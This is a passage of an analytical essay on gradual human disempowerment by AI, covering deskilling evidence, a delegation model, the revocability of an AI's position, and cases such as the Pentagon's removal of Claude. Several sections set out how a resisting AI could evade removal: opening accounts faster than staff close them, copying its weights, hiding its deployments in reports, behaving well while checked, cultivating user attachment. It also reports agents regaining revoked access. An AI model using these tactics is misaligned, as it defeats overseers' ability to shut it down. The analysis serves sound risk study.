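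Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and fight back. A belief can itself change events, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of disempowerment might likewise produce a political movement that stops it.

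His criticism is a little too strong, since redistribution is a form of opposition and Kulveit and colleagues do consider it. But their argument shows only that resistance becomes harder as the losses accumulate, not that people will wait until it is too hard, and we have no good way to estimate how likely they are to wait.

### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano described a similar slow loss of control in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error, he argued, works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes it prevented, and an investor can measure wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap between how well organisations pursue easily measured goals and how well they pursue others, because it lets them test huge numbers of strategies against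 whatever they can measure.

At first the measurable goal and the real one roughly agree. Suppose a hospital rewards its purchasing agent for reducing the shortages that wards report. The agent orders more carefully, and shortages fall. Later it finds that a longer reporting form also reduces reports. The managers notice, drop the longer form and count empty shelves instead. Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while by improving their measures and banning particular abuses. Eventually, he expects, the systems will become too complex for people to correct by reasoning, so people will leave the correcting to more systems, which also pursue something measurable.

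Many people would vaguely sense that something was wrong. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would mostly be badly directed. A country that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Because people would be getting richer for a while, educated people would disagree about whether the situation was bad, and people might never all agree that they had lost control.

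An old objection to this account is that tools without goals of their own can't take over, just as spreadsheets haven't despite how many firms depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the economy and the state already reward some outcomes that people don't want, and that AI may pursue those outcomes more aggressively than human employees do. For example, an automated sales system told to maximise profit might deceive a pensioner when a human manager with the same instruction might refuse, even though the system has no goals of its own.

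According to the reply, people could lose control without an AI gaining it. The objection is right that an AI without a goal would not attempt a takeover. But if a later model with goals of its own replaced the tool, it would hold the same position.

Another objection is that the owners of AI systems keep the power because they can read the accounts, dismiss the managers and sell the company. Christiano replies that investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking they influence the world. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital will not protect people from disempowerment. An owner has to understand a business to direct it, but insisting on understanding every decision may mean losing to a rival who doesn't.

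Ownership still matters, though. It depends on courts and police, and as long as those answer to people, an owner who becomes suspicious can act. If owners keep control, most other people might still lose their influence, but to a small group of rich people rather than to an AI.

### Why one organisation can't simply stop

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could produce this loss of control in three stages. The first is self-reinforcing dependence. Organisations begin by letting AI write emails and do administrative work, and later let it supervise departments and run supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up.

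In the next stage, irreversible entanglement, essential services can no longer run without AI, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. In the final stage, cession of authority, governments feel forced to rely on automated systems because an army that removed AI from its defences would be at the mercy of one that hadn't. Each decision along the way looks sensible because it saves time or money.

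Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a possible sequence and don't offer data on how far it has gone. Their comparison with the power grid supports the claim about entanglement better than the claim about ceding authority, because modern societies depend on electricity but aren't governed by the grid.

Competition might also prevent the problem, since a customer who distrusts one AI can buy another, which by Emerson's rule leaves each supplier with less power. But a customer who can drop one company's model, as in the Pentagon's removal of Claude, may still be unable to do the work without AI.

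Competition can also push everyone into a choice that nobody likes. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that handing work to AI can be sensible for each user but harmful when everyone does it, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten hospitals share a drug database. Each can save £2 million a year by no longer checking its AI agent's entries, but each unchecked agent introduces errors that cost every hospital £0.5 million. A hospital that stops checking gains £1.5 million whatever the others do. If all ten stop, each saves £2 million but loses £5 million, leaving it £3 million worse off than if they had all kept checking.

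Hila also draws on the economist Brian Arthur's work on lock-in, in which a product stays dominant because so many people already use it. Suppose an AI product is worth 5 points to a hospital plus 0.1 for every other hospital that uses it, and a safer product is worth 7 points plus the same bonus. If 40 other hospitals use the first product and none uses the second, staying is worth 9 points and switching alone is worth 7. If all 41 switched together, each would get 11 points, but no hospital has a reason to switch first.

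Both problems have known solutions. The hospitals could agree to check their entries, or a regulator could require it, and Hila thinks communication and institutional rules can prevent the worst outcomes. The trap is therefore weakest among a few organisations that can make binding agreements, and strongest among rival states, which have no higher authority to enforce a deal.

### How people lose a skill

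If the hospital switches off its purchasing agent a month after closing the old ordering desk, it can probably rehire the clerks. After ten years, most of them will have retired, the suppliers' phone numbers will be out of date, and no college will teach the job. The agent may be no more capable than when it arrived, but it will be much harder to replace. This is the best argument that an AI's position alone can be enough for people to lose control to it, because how much they depend on it is determined by what they can do without it.

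Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

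The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

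The study was observational, and the second group of patients was slightly younger and included fewer women. Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so these differences partly offset each other. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after the doctors had been exposed to AI. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

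The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, treats their contrary results as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from the software over time. The Polish result is therefore a good reason to look for lost skill elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that AI generally causes deskilling.

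Even a modest loss of human skill makes removing an AI more harmful. Suppose a clinic finds adenomas in 28% of patients without AI and 34% with it. Switching the AI off would lower the detection rate by six percentage points. If the doctors' unaided rate fell to 22% while the rate with AI stayed at 34%, switching it off would lower detection by twelve points, even though the AI had not improved.

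Students who rely on an AI may never learn a skill. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not score lower than the control group. So the harm to learning depends on how people use the system as well as on how capable it is.

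### The enrichment-paradox model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned this mechanism into a mathematical model. Human skill H runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part represents learning. People learn at a rate α, but only from the share of work they still do themselves, 1 − D. H appears in this part because people learn faster when they already know something. The small number ε, set at 0.01, represents what schools and manuals could teach people with no skill. The second part represents forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

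Delegation follows its own equation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as human skill, H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H), and γ measures how strongly they respond. The δ term represents pressure to do what everyone else is doing. Together, the equations form a loop in which delegation reduces skill and lower skill makes delegation more attractive.

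Park and colleagues simulated a population of 100 over 200 time steps to see how much skill people would keep at each level of AI capability.

| AI capability (K) | Human skill that remains (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The fall in people's skill is steepest when the AI's ability is about 0.85, the paper's "critical threshold". An AI that improved from 0.80 to 0.90 would be only slightly more useful, but people would lose most of their skill. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. An AI at the critical threshold is still worse than a fully skilled person, so the model describes people losing their independence to a system of fairly modest ability.

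However, the threshold comes from the simulation. In the equations alone, highly skilled people who delegate very little stay that way for any K below 1. In the simulation, random events push some people into heavy delegation even when K is below 1, and others follow.

Recovery is slow because learning needs some skill to build on. If people stopped using AI completely, D would be 0 and skill would grow at the rate α(H + ε)(1 − H). That is 0.01α when H is 0 and about 0.26α when H is 0.5, so people with half their skill learn about 25 times as fast as people with none. Solving the equation gives a time of about 4.6/α to go from no skill to half, and more than half of that time is needed to reach H = 0.1. Going from a quarter to half takes about 1.1/α.

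Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. They estimate the recovery time at around 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. This is about 20 times too long, because learning speeds up as skill returns. In their sensitivity test, cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 lengthened recovery less than threefold, from 28 to 78 time units.

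Dependence becomes permanent in the model because nobody stops delegating. People could relearn the skill, but once H is near 0 the AI is better at everything, so they have no reason to practise. Even if they did start relearning, a slow recovery would be disastrous in an emergency, since a hospital that runs out of dressings within days can't wait years for new staff to learn the job.

Compulsory practice helps people keep their skill (H) in the simulations. With K at 0.9, doing a fifth of the work without AI raises H by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Doing two fifths without AI raises it to 0.53. Unreliable AI also helps, because people have to practise when it is unavailable. If that is a quarter of the time, H rises from 0.13 to 0.35.

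The model has had only weak tests. Park and colleagues matched it to losses of skill in education, medicine, navigation and aviation, but they chose each field's value of β from a single measurement, which for medicine came from the colonoscopy study, so the model could hardly fail to fit. A larger test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fitted these well with only three parameters, but it used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and most of the data come from before people had chatbots. Many other changes in schools over those two decades could also have affected the scores.

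None of these data show a sudden collapse at a threshold or a failure to recover after people stop using AI. Park and colleagues accept this and call the threshold a hypothesis. They estimate K by dividing AI scores on professional tests by expert scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. By that measure, AI passed the threshold years ago. But they concede that test scores may exaggerate how well a system does real work, so we can't use the estimate to judge whether professional skills are about to collapse.

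### Cannot, will not, and rule by an AI

People may be unable to switch AI off, they may be unwilling to, or an AI may rule over them. These three outcomes have different causes, and one can happen without the others, but writers on this subject often treat them as one.

People may be unable to switch an AI off because they have no alternative to it or because it can stop them. Christiano raised both problems in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he imagined a collective system of AIs that had become much more powerful than humanity. A hospital that relies on an AI for ordering and no longer has an ordering desk has the first problem. It can switch the AI off, but patients will suffer. OpenAI had a mild and temporary version of the second when its agents kept regaining access that the company had removed. The first problem can arise with an AI of any ability if people have lost the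 skills or closed the offices they would need to replace it, while the second requires a system that can resist.

An AI will stay on if people could manage without it but those who decide prefer to keep it. The ten hospitals with the shared database are in this situation, and so are the people in the enrichment-paradox model who never go back to practising. This outcome is the easiest to reverse, because a new law or a change of mind would be enough. But it can turn into the first outcome, because people go without practice for as long as they keep the AI on.

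An AI rules people if its aims prevail when they conflict with theirs, and people can depend on an AI without this being the case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to restore that influence. People who delegate a great deal, it notes, may still keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the first half of *What failure looks like*, people lose their influence but nothing clearly takes their place, because millions of systems are pursuing different measurable goals.

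Christiano comes closer to describing rule by AI near the end of the essay, where military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The leaders still have their formal authority, but any response they attempt depends on the same systems. This could happen without a spectacular attack, but it requires systems that seek influence and understand the situation well enough to choose when to act, and dependence wouldn't by itself produce that motive or that understanding.

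An AI would need less skill to take control if people already depended on it. An AI that people can shut down without harming themselves has to avoid discovery completely, but one that runs a country's food distribution might survive discovery because the government would hesitate to stop it. Position can therefore greatly raise the takeover potential of a fairly weak system, if that system, or several that cooperate, controls enough of what people need. A country that depends on a thousand unrelated AI products may be unable to give up AI, but each product controls only a small part of what the country needs.

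## Which forms of an AI's position can people take back?

A country that wanted to stop relying on an AI would have to take back several things, some much easier to recover than others. A company can cancel a password in a minute, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Revocability means whether people can take back a given form of position, how fast, and what they would lose by doing so. The times in the table are rough estimates for a system that doesn't resist, and the last column describes what might change if it did.

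| Form of position | Who can take it back | How fast | Main cost | If the system resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and permissions | Whoever runs the account or network | Minutes to days | Other programs that use the same credential stop working | It could open new accounts as people closed old ones |
| Money and computing power | The legal owner, banks, courts, cloud companies | Hours to weeks | Disruption for innocent customers | It could spend the money first or act through people who hide its role |
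| Copies on the developer's servers | The developer, perhaps on a government's orders | Minutes to days | Every customer loses the service | It could copy its weights elsewhere first |
| Copies elsewhere | Each person or company that has one | Possibly never | Anything from police work to worldwide damage | It could move and multiply |
| Integration into workflows | The organisation that uses it | Months to years | Rebuilding software, retraining staff, slower work | It could make itself harder to replace |
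| Official roles | The government, parliament or a court | Days to months | Embarrassment, or disruption if the role is real | It would need officials who kept obeying it |
| Trust | The people who trust it | At once after an obvious failure, otherwise slowly | Time spent checking its work | It could behave well while people were checking |

### Credentials, money and computing power

People can close an account quickly once they know they should. OpenAI closed its agents' administrator accounts the day it learned of their attack on Hugging Face, but agents had first got onto the internet without permission 55 days earlier. Nearly all of that delay came from failing to understand what was happening.

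Revoking an AI's access can disrupt other work, depending on how the organisation set up its accounts. Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent logs in to the stock database with the same password as 30 other programs. Changing the password to cut off the agent also stops those programs until somebody updates each one. If every program has its own password, the hospital can cut off the agent without stopping the others.

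A system that resisted could open new accounts while staff closed its existing ones. If it had 20 accounts and opened three an hour while staff closed five, they would need ten hours to close them all. If it opened six an hour, they would never finish. Staff could instead disconnect the whole network, but that would stop everyone's work.

An AI's money is usually in the name of a person or company, so a bank or court can freeze it as it would anyone else's. For example, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) describes a corruption case in which the Albanian authorities froze more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Investigators would first have to connect the money to the AI, and a freeze doesn't recover money the AI has already spent or remove what it bought, such as a server room.

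A cloud company can end a server rental within minutes. But if an AI system has rented servers from ten companies through ten different people, each company first has to discover what it is hosting.

### Copies on the developer's servers

A developer that runs every copy of a model itself can withdraw the model everywhere at once, but it has to know where the copies are. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found one more version of its research model almost a week after shutting down the others.

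According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported a requirement for "effective shutdown controls". In November, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant. A special switch adds little if the developer can already turn off the servers, but a legal requirement might still be useful if it made developers keep a list of all copies of their models and practise shutting them down.

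Governments can also order a developer to suspend a model. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 may be an example. El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude* links to a story in which, according to its headline, Anthropic blocked its most advanced AI models on the orders of the United States. The headline doesn't name Fable 5, give the government's reasons or show how fast Anthropic acted. At most, it suggests that a government can cut off a model's users everywhere by giving an order to one company. Such an order would have little effect on a model whose weights were already public.

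### Copies elsewhere

A developer that has published a model's weights can take down its own download page, but people who already have the file can keep it, run it and pass it on, as can anyone who has stolen unpublished weights.

Storing a model is much easier than running one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running it at a useful speed, however, takes several specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Governments might therefore stop most of the running copies by controlling the chips, even without finding every stored copy.

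Finding nearly all the copies may not be enough. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and each search finds and deletes 90% of those that remain. After three searches, one copy will be left on average, and the chance that none is left is only about 37%. Two more searches would raise that chance to about 99%. But if each remaining copy made nine new ones between searches, there would be about 1,000 again before the next search.

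Michael Vermeer examined more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND. He asked what governments could do about a hostile AI that had already spread around the world, and assessed three options:

- Nuclear explosions in space. These produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. An American test 400 km above the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Covering the world would take many explosions, which would also cut the power to hospitals and water pumps. Shielded computers might survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack.
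- Shutting down the internet. It has no central switch, because tens of thousands of separately run networks exchange traffic with each other. Copies could keep running on local machines even if the shutdown worked, while people would lose the payments, deliveries and communications they needed to respond.
- Releasing other AI systems. Specialised programs could hunt down the hostile copies or occupy the computing power they need. They might also fail, damage ordinary systems or get out of control themselves.

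Vermeer found no dependable remedy among them. The costs would also make governments hesitate. Suppose a worldwide internet shutdown would cost $10 trillion and has a 20% chance of removing the AI. It is worth trying only if leaving the AI alone would cost more than $50 trillion. If the government is only 50% sure that the AI is dangerous, that figure doubles to $100 trillion. An AI that had spread this far could therefore protect itself for a while just by not appearing very dangerous.

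### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The fullest case of an organisation removing an AI from its work came in 2026, when the Pentagon removed Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The company announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Military staff used Claude for tasks including analysing intelligence and writing software.

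The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's objection that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability. Amodei replied for Anthropic that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The Pentagon also argued that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons.

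On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and certain other agencies up to six months, according to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he considered the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that it had formally notified Anthropic of the designation. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, so the Pentagon had to remove one of its main AI tools during a war.

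Claude was easier to replace than what people had built around it. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. But Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that developers had created with Anthropic's programming tool. Military Times reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

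Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, predicted that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, one official said, staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, including searches of large datasets, by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. They could still do this partly because Claude had arrived too recently for them to have lost the skill.

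Some staff delayed the change. A Pentagon technologist told Military Times that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle. Others complied but thought the change was wasteful.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon announced in early October that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", a little over seven months after the order and more than a month after the deadline.

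The BBC had asked about Claude after several people said it was still in wide use. In its report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter said staff had used Claude for intelligence work and in operations against Iran as recently as the week before. The BBC's sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's timeline. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, thought the delay showed that such systems "are not just plug and play".

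The Pentagon may have kept using Claude even after the October announcement. When a CNBC interviewer asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered that it wasn't doing so for war or supply chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), does not rule out other uses.

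The removal still took much less time than Saunders had predicted it would take to certify a replacement, but an organisation can switch off a tool before its replacement is ready. The Pentagon also treated the change as urgent.

How much users lost in the transition is harder to judge. Michael told reporters that it had "been great", that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok faster than both. In the spring, however, an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but attributed this mainly to features those systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents.

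As Emerson's rule would predict, the large defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected hardly any disruption because none of its work depended on a single supplier.

Anthropic also fought the decision in court. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled in its favour on one of the government's two legal grounds. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2–1 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this request on 18 November. A supplier's legal rights can thus slow or reverse the removal of its AI, even though the AI has no such rights.

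The appeals court's reasoning partly concerned who controls a deployed model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This is close to Lange's view that a provider's control over an AI is part of the provider's own power.

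### What the Pentagon case leaves untested

Staff who found Claude useful and a company that wanted to keep its customer delayed the model's removal. Claude itself did nothing to prevent it. Kahn told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon.

An AI trying to avoid removal would have had opportunities to make it harder. The Pentagon told contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. If contractors had used the AI to help write those reports, it could have left out some of the places where it was running. An AI that writes software could also make its programs difficult for a competitor to take over. We can't tell from the seven months in this case how long it would take to remove an AI that did these things, or whether people would notice that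 the removal was incomplete.

The other limit is that the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' AI, so it took back one supplier's position while AI's position in the department was probably growing. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks. The Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI. By September, one official was refusing to see staff whose work hadn't been through an AI system at least once.

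Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the department should use several. Using several makes any single supplier easier to remove, but an organisation that can always turn to another model never has to find out whether it could manage with none. Having several suppliers would help very little if all the available models had the same dangerous flaw or cooperated with each other.

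Even Anthropic's position in the rest of the government recovered. In February, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, began removing the company from its purchasing lists, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. On 27 October, Anthropic announced a new agreement with the agency, giving public bodies a 40% discount. The company said that about 500 federal, state and local organisations were using Claude and that weekly use of the government version had grown about eightfold since February, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

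### Albania's AI minister

An official title can give an AI much less position than it seems to. On 18 September 2025, Albania's parliament approved a government that included Diella, an AI system with the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a role in public procurement, where the European Commission has repeatedly criticised Albania for corruption.

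A year later, Diella had no ministry building, staff or budget of its own. ABC Color reports that journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network couldn't find out what it did in public tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

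The authorities froze the €40 million as part of an investigation into the agency that built and runs Diella. Prosecutors suspect its managers of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director was under house arrest by September 2026, but nobody had found signs that the suspects had used Diella itself.

Rama could presumably take away the title of minister in a reshuffle, and public purchasing would continue much as before. An AI that really chose the winners of tenders would be harder to remove once the government had closed the offices that used to choose them. The title might then help the AI keep its position, because officials are used to obeying ministers, but only if they kept obeying the AI after the government had dismissed it.

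Nobody has named a person who is legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. A company that unfairly lost a contract would need to know who could reverse the decision. Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says people will be able to check the whole process by hand. If they can, and if somebody has the authority to act on what they find, the government could correct individual decisions without removing either system.

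### Trust and the return of GPT-4o

An organisation can order its staff to stop using an AI, or to act as if they didn't trust it, but it can't order them to stop trusting it. The hospital whose pharmacists no longer check the purchasing agent's orders could tell them to resume checking, but with 200 orders a day and three minutes per check, this would take ten hours of work every day. After a few months without finding an error, the pharmacists would probably become careless again, so a system that aimed to keep people's trust could do so by waiting.

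Trust in a model also includes knowing which of its answers to check, as Pentagon staff did after months of working with Claude. Kahn worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Trust carried over from one model to the next can therefore be least accurate just after the change.

Users who are attached to a model can even get its developer to bring it back after withdrawing it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model it had made too flattering that April, from ChatGPT. It wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with one system. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore the model for paying customers, and it was back within a week.

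OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice. It said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI could have switched the model off in a day, but retiring it took just over six months, nearly as long as the Pentagon needed to remove Claude from its classified networks.

GPT-4o's warm manner helped create the attachment behind the protests, but the model didn't organise them. A system with the goal of staying in service could deliberately encourage such attachment, and its users might defend it without knowing they were part of a plan. OpenAI might have refused to bring GPT-4o back if it had thought the model was dangerous. But users would still have had to believe a warning from OpenAI, and some might have trusted the model more than the company.

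## What must an AI control before it can do without people?

An AI that nobody could remove would still need people to run its power stations, make its chips and mend its cooling pumps. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has proposed a milestone for when AI no longer needs people, which is a self-sufficient AI population. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines this as a set of AI systems and all their supporting equipment that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

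The definition covers position as well as capability. Suppose an AI could run every power station in a country through robots, but people still did that work. If the people all died, the grid might fail before the AI could build the robots. Cotra doesn't expect such a gap between capability and position to last long. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to.

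### The supply chain behind a running copy

A running copy of an AI needs a working chip and electricity, and both depend on a long chain of other work. The links in the table follow Cotra's account, and the times are rough estimates.

| Link | Work the AI would have to take over | How soon a stoppage would reduce the number of running copies |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Running and repairing power stations and lines, and later building new ones | Hours to weeks |
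| Data centres | Maintaining the buildings, wiring and cooling | Days to months |
| Robots | Making and repairing the machines that do the other physical work | Months to years |
| Chips | Making silicon wafers and etching circuits onto them | Years |
| Mines | Digging up high-purity quartz and other materials | Years |

An AI could survive for a while without the parts of its supply chain that it needs less urgently, such as chip production. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and it made no new ones, 35% would still work after ten years and 4% after thirty. It might use that time to learn how to make chips, but it would need to keep the electricity on from the first day.

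In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra asks how far an industry's output would fall if nobody could work in it. Today it would fall by 100% in every major industry. Combine harvesters, for example, can't farm by themselves. An industry reaches what she calls adequacy when output would fall by less than 100%. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise without people.

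Being able to make AI without people isn't quite enough for self-sufficiency, because the AI population must also replace its chips as fast as they fail. Suppose it runs on 10 million chips, 2 million of them fail each year, and factories make 5 million new ones with human help. If output fell by half without people, the factories would make 2.5 million chips a year and the population would still gain 500,000. If output fell by 90%, they would make only 500,000 and the population would shrink.

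### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Timothy Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is about fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

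Lee's doubts come from robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour, seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars now work, but he expects that most taxis won't be driverless for years. These companies had to make a profit and satisfy regulators. An AI that had already seized control could ignore the regulators, but it would still have to build the factories.

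Cotra and Lee also disagree about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is that the software isn't good enough at operating the body. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which lack the touch sensors and fine movement that let a person pick something up without crushing it.

One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its hands or its control is to have a skilled person operate it remotely. If she can do the job, the hands are good enough and the control needs to improve. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch.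 This evidence favours Cotra's view on dexterity. It is weaker evidence about cost, because people have mostly used remote control where nobody could be physically present.

Lee's other concern is durability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. But if a motor in its elbow failed after one week, it would have saved only about $5,000 by then, so whether it was worth using would depend on the cost of repairs.

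Durability also affects how many robots the AI would have to make. To keep ten million robots at work, factories must replace one million a year if each lasts ten years, and 120 million a year if each lasts a month.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 were shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Other counts for the same six months range from about 19,100, in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), to nearly 25,000, an estimate by the research firm IDC cited in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). By the end of September, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to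 IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

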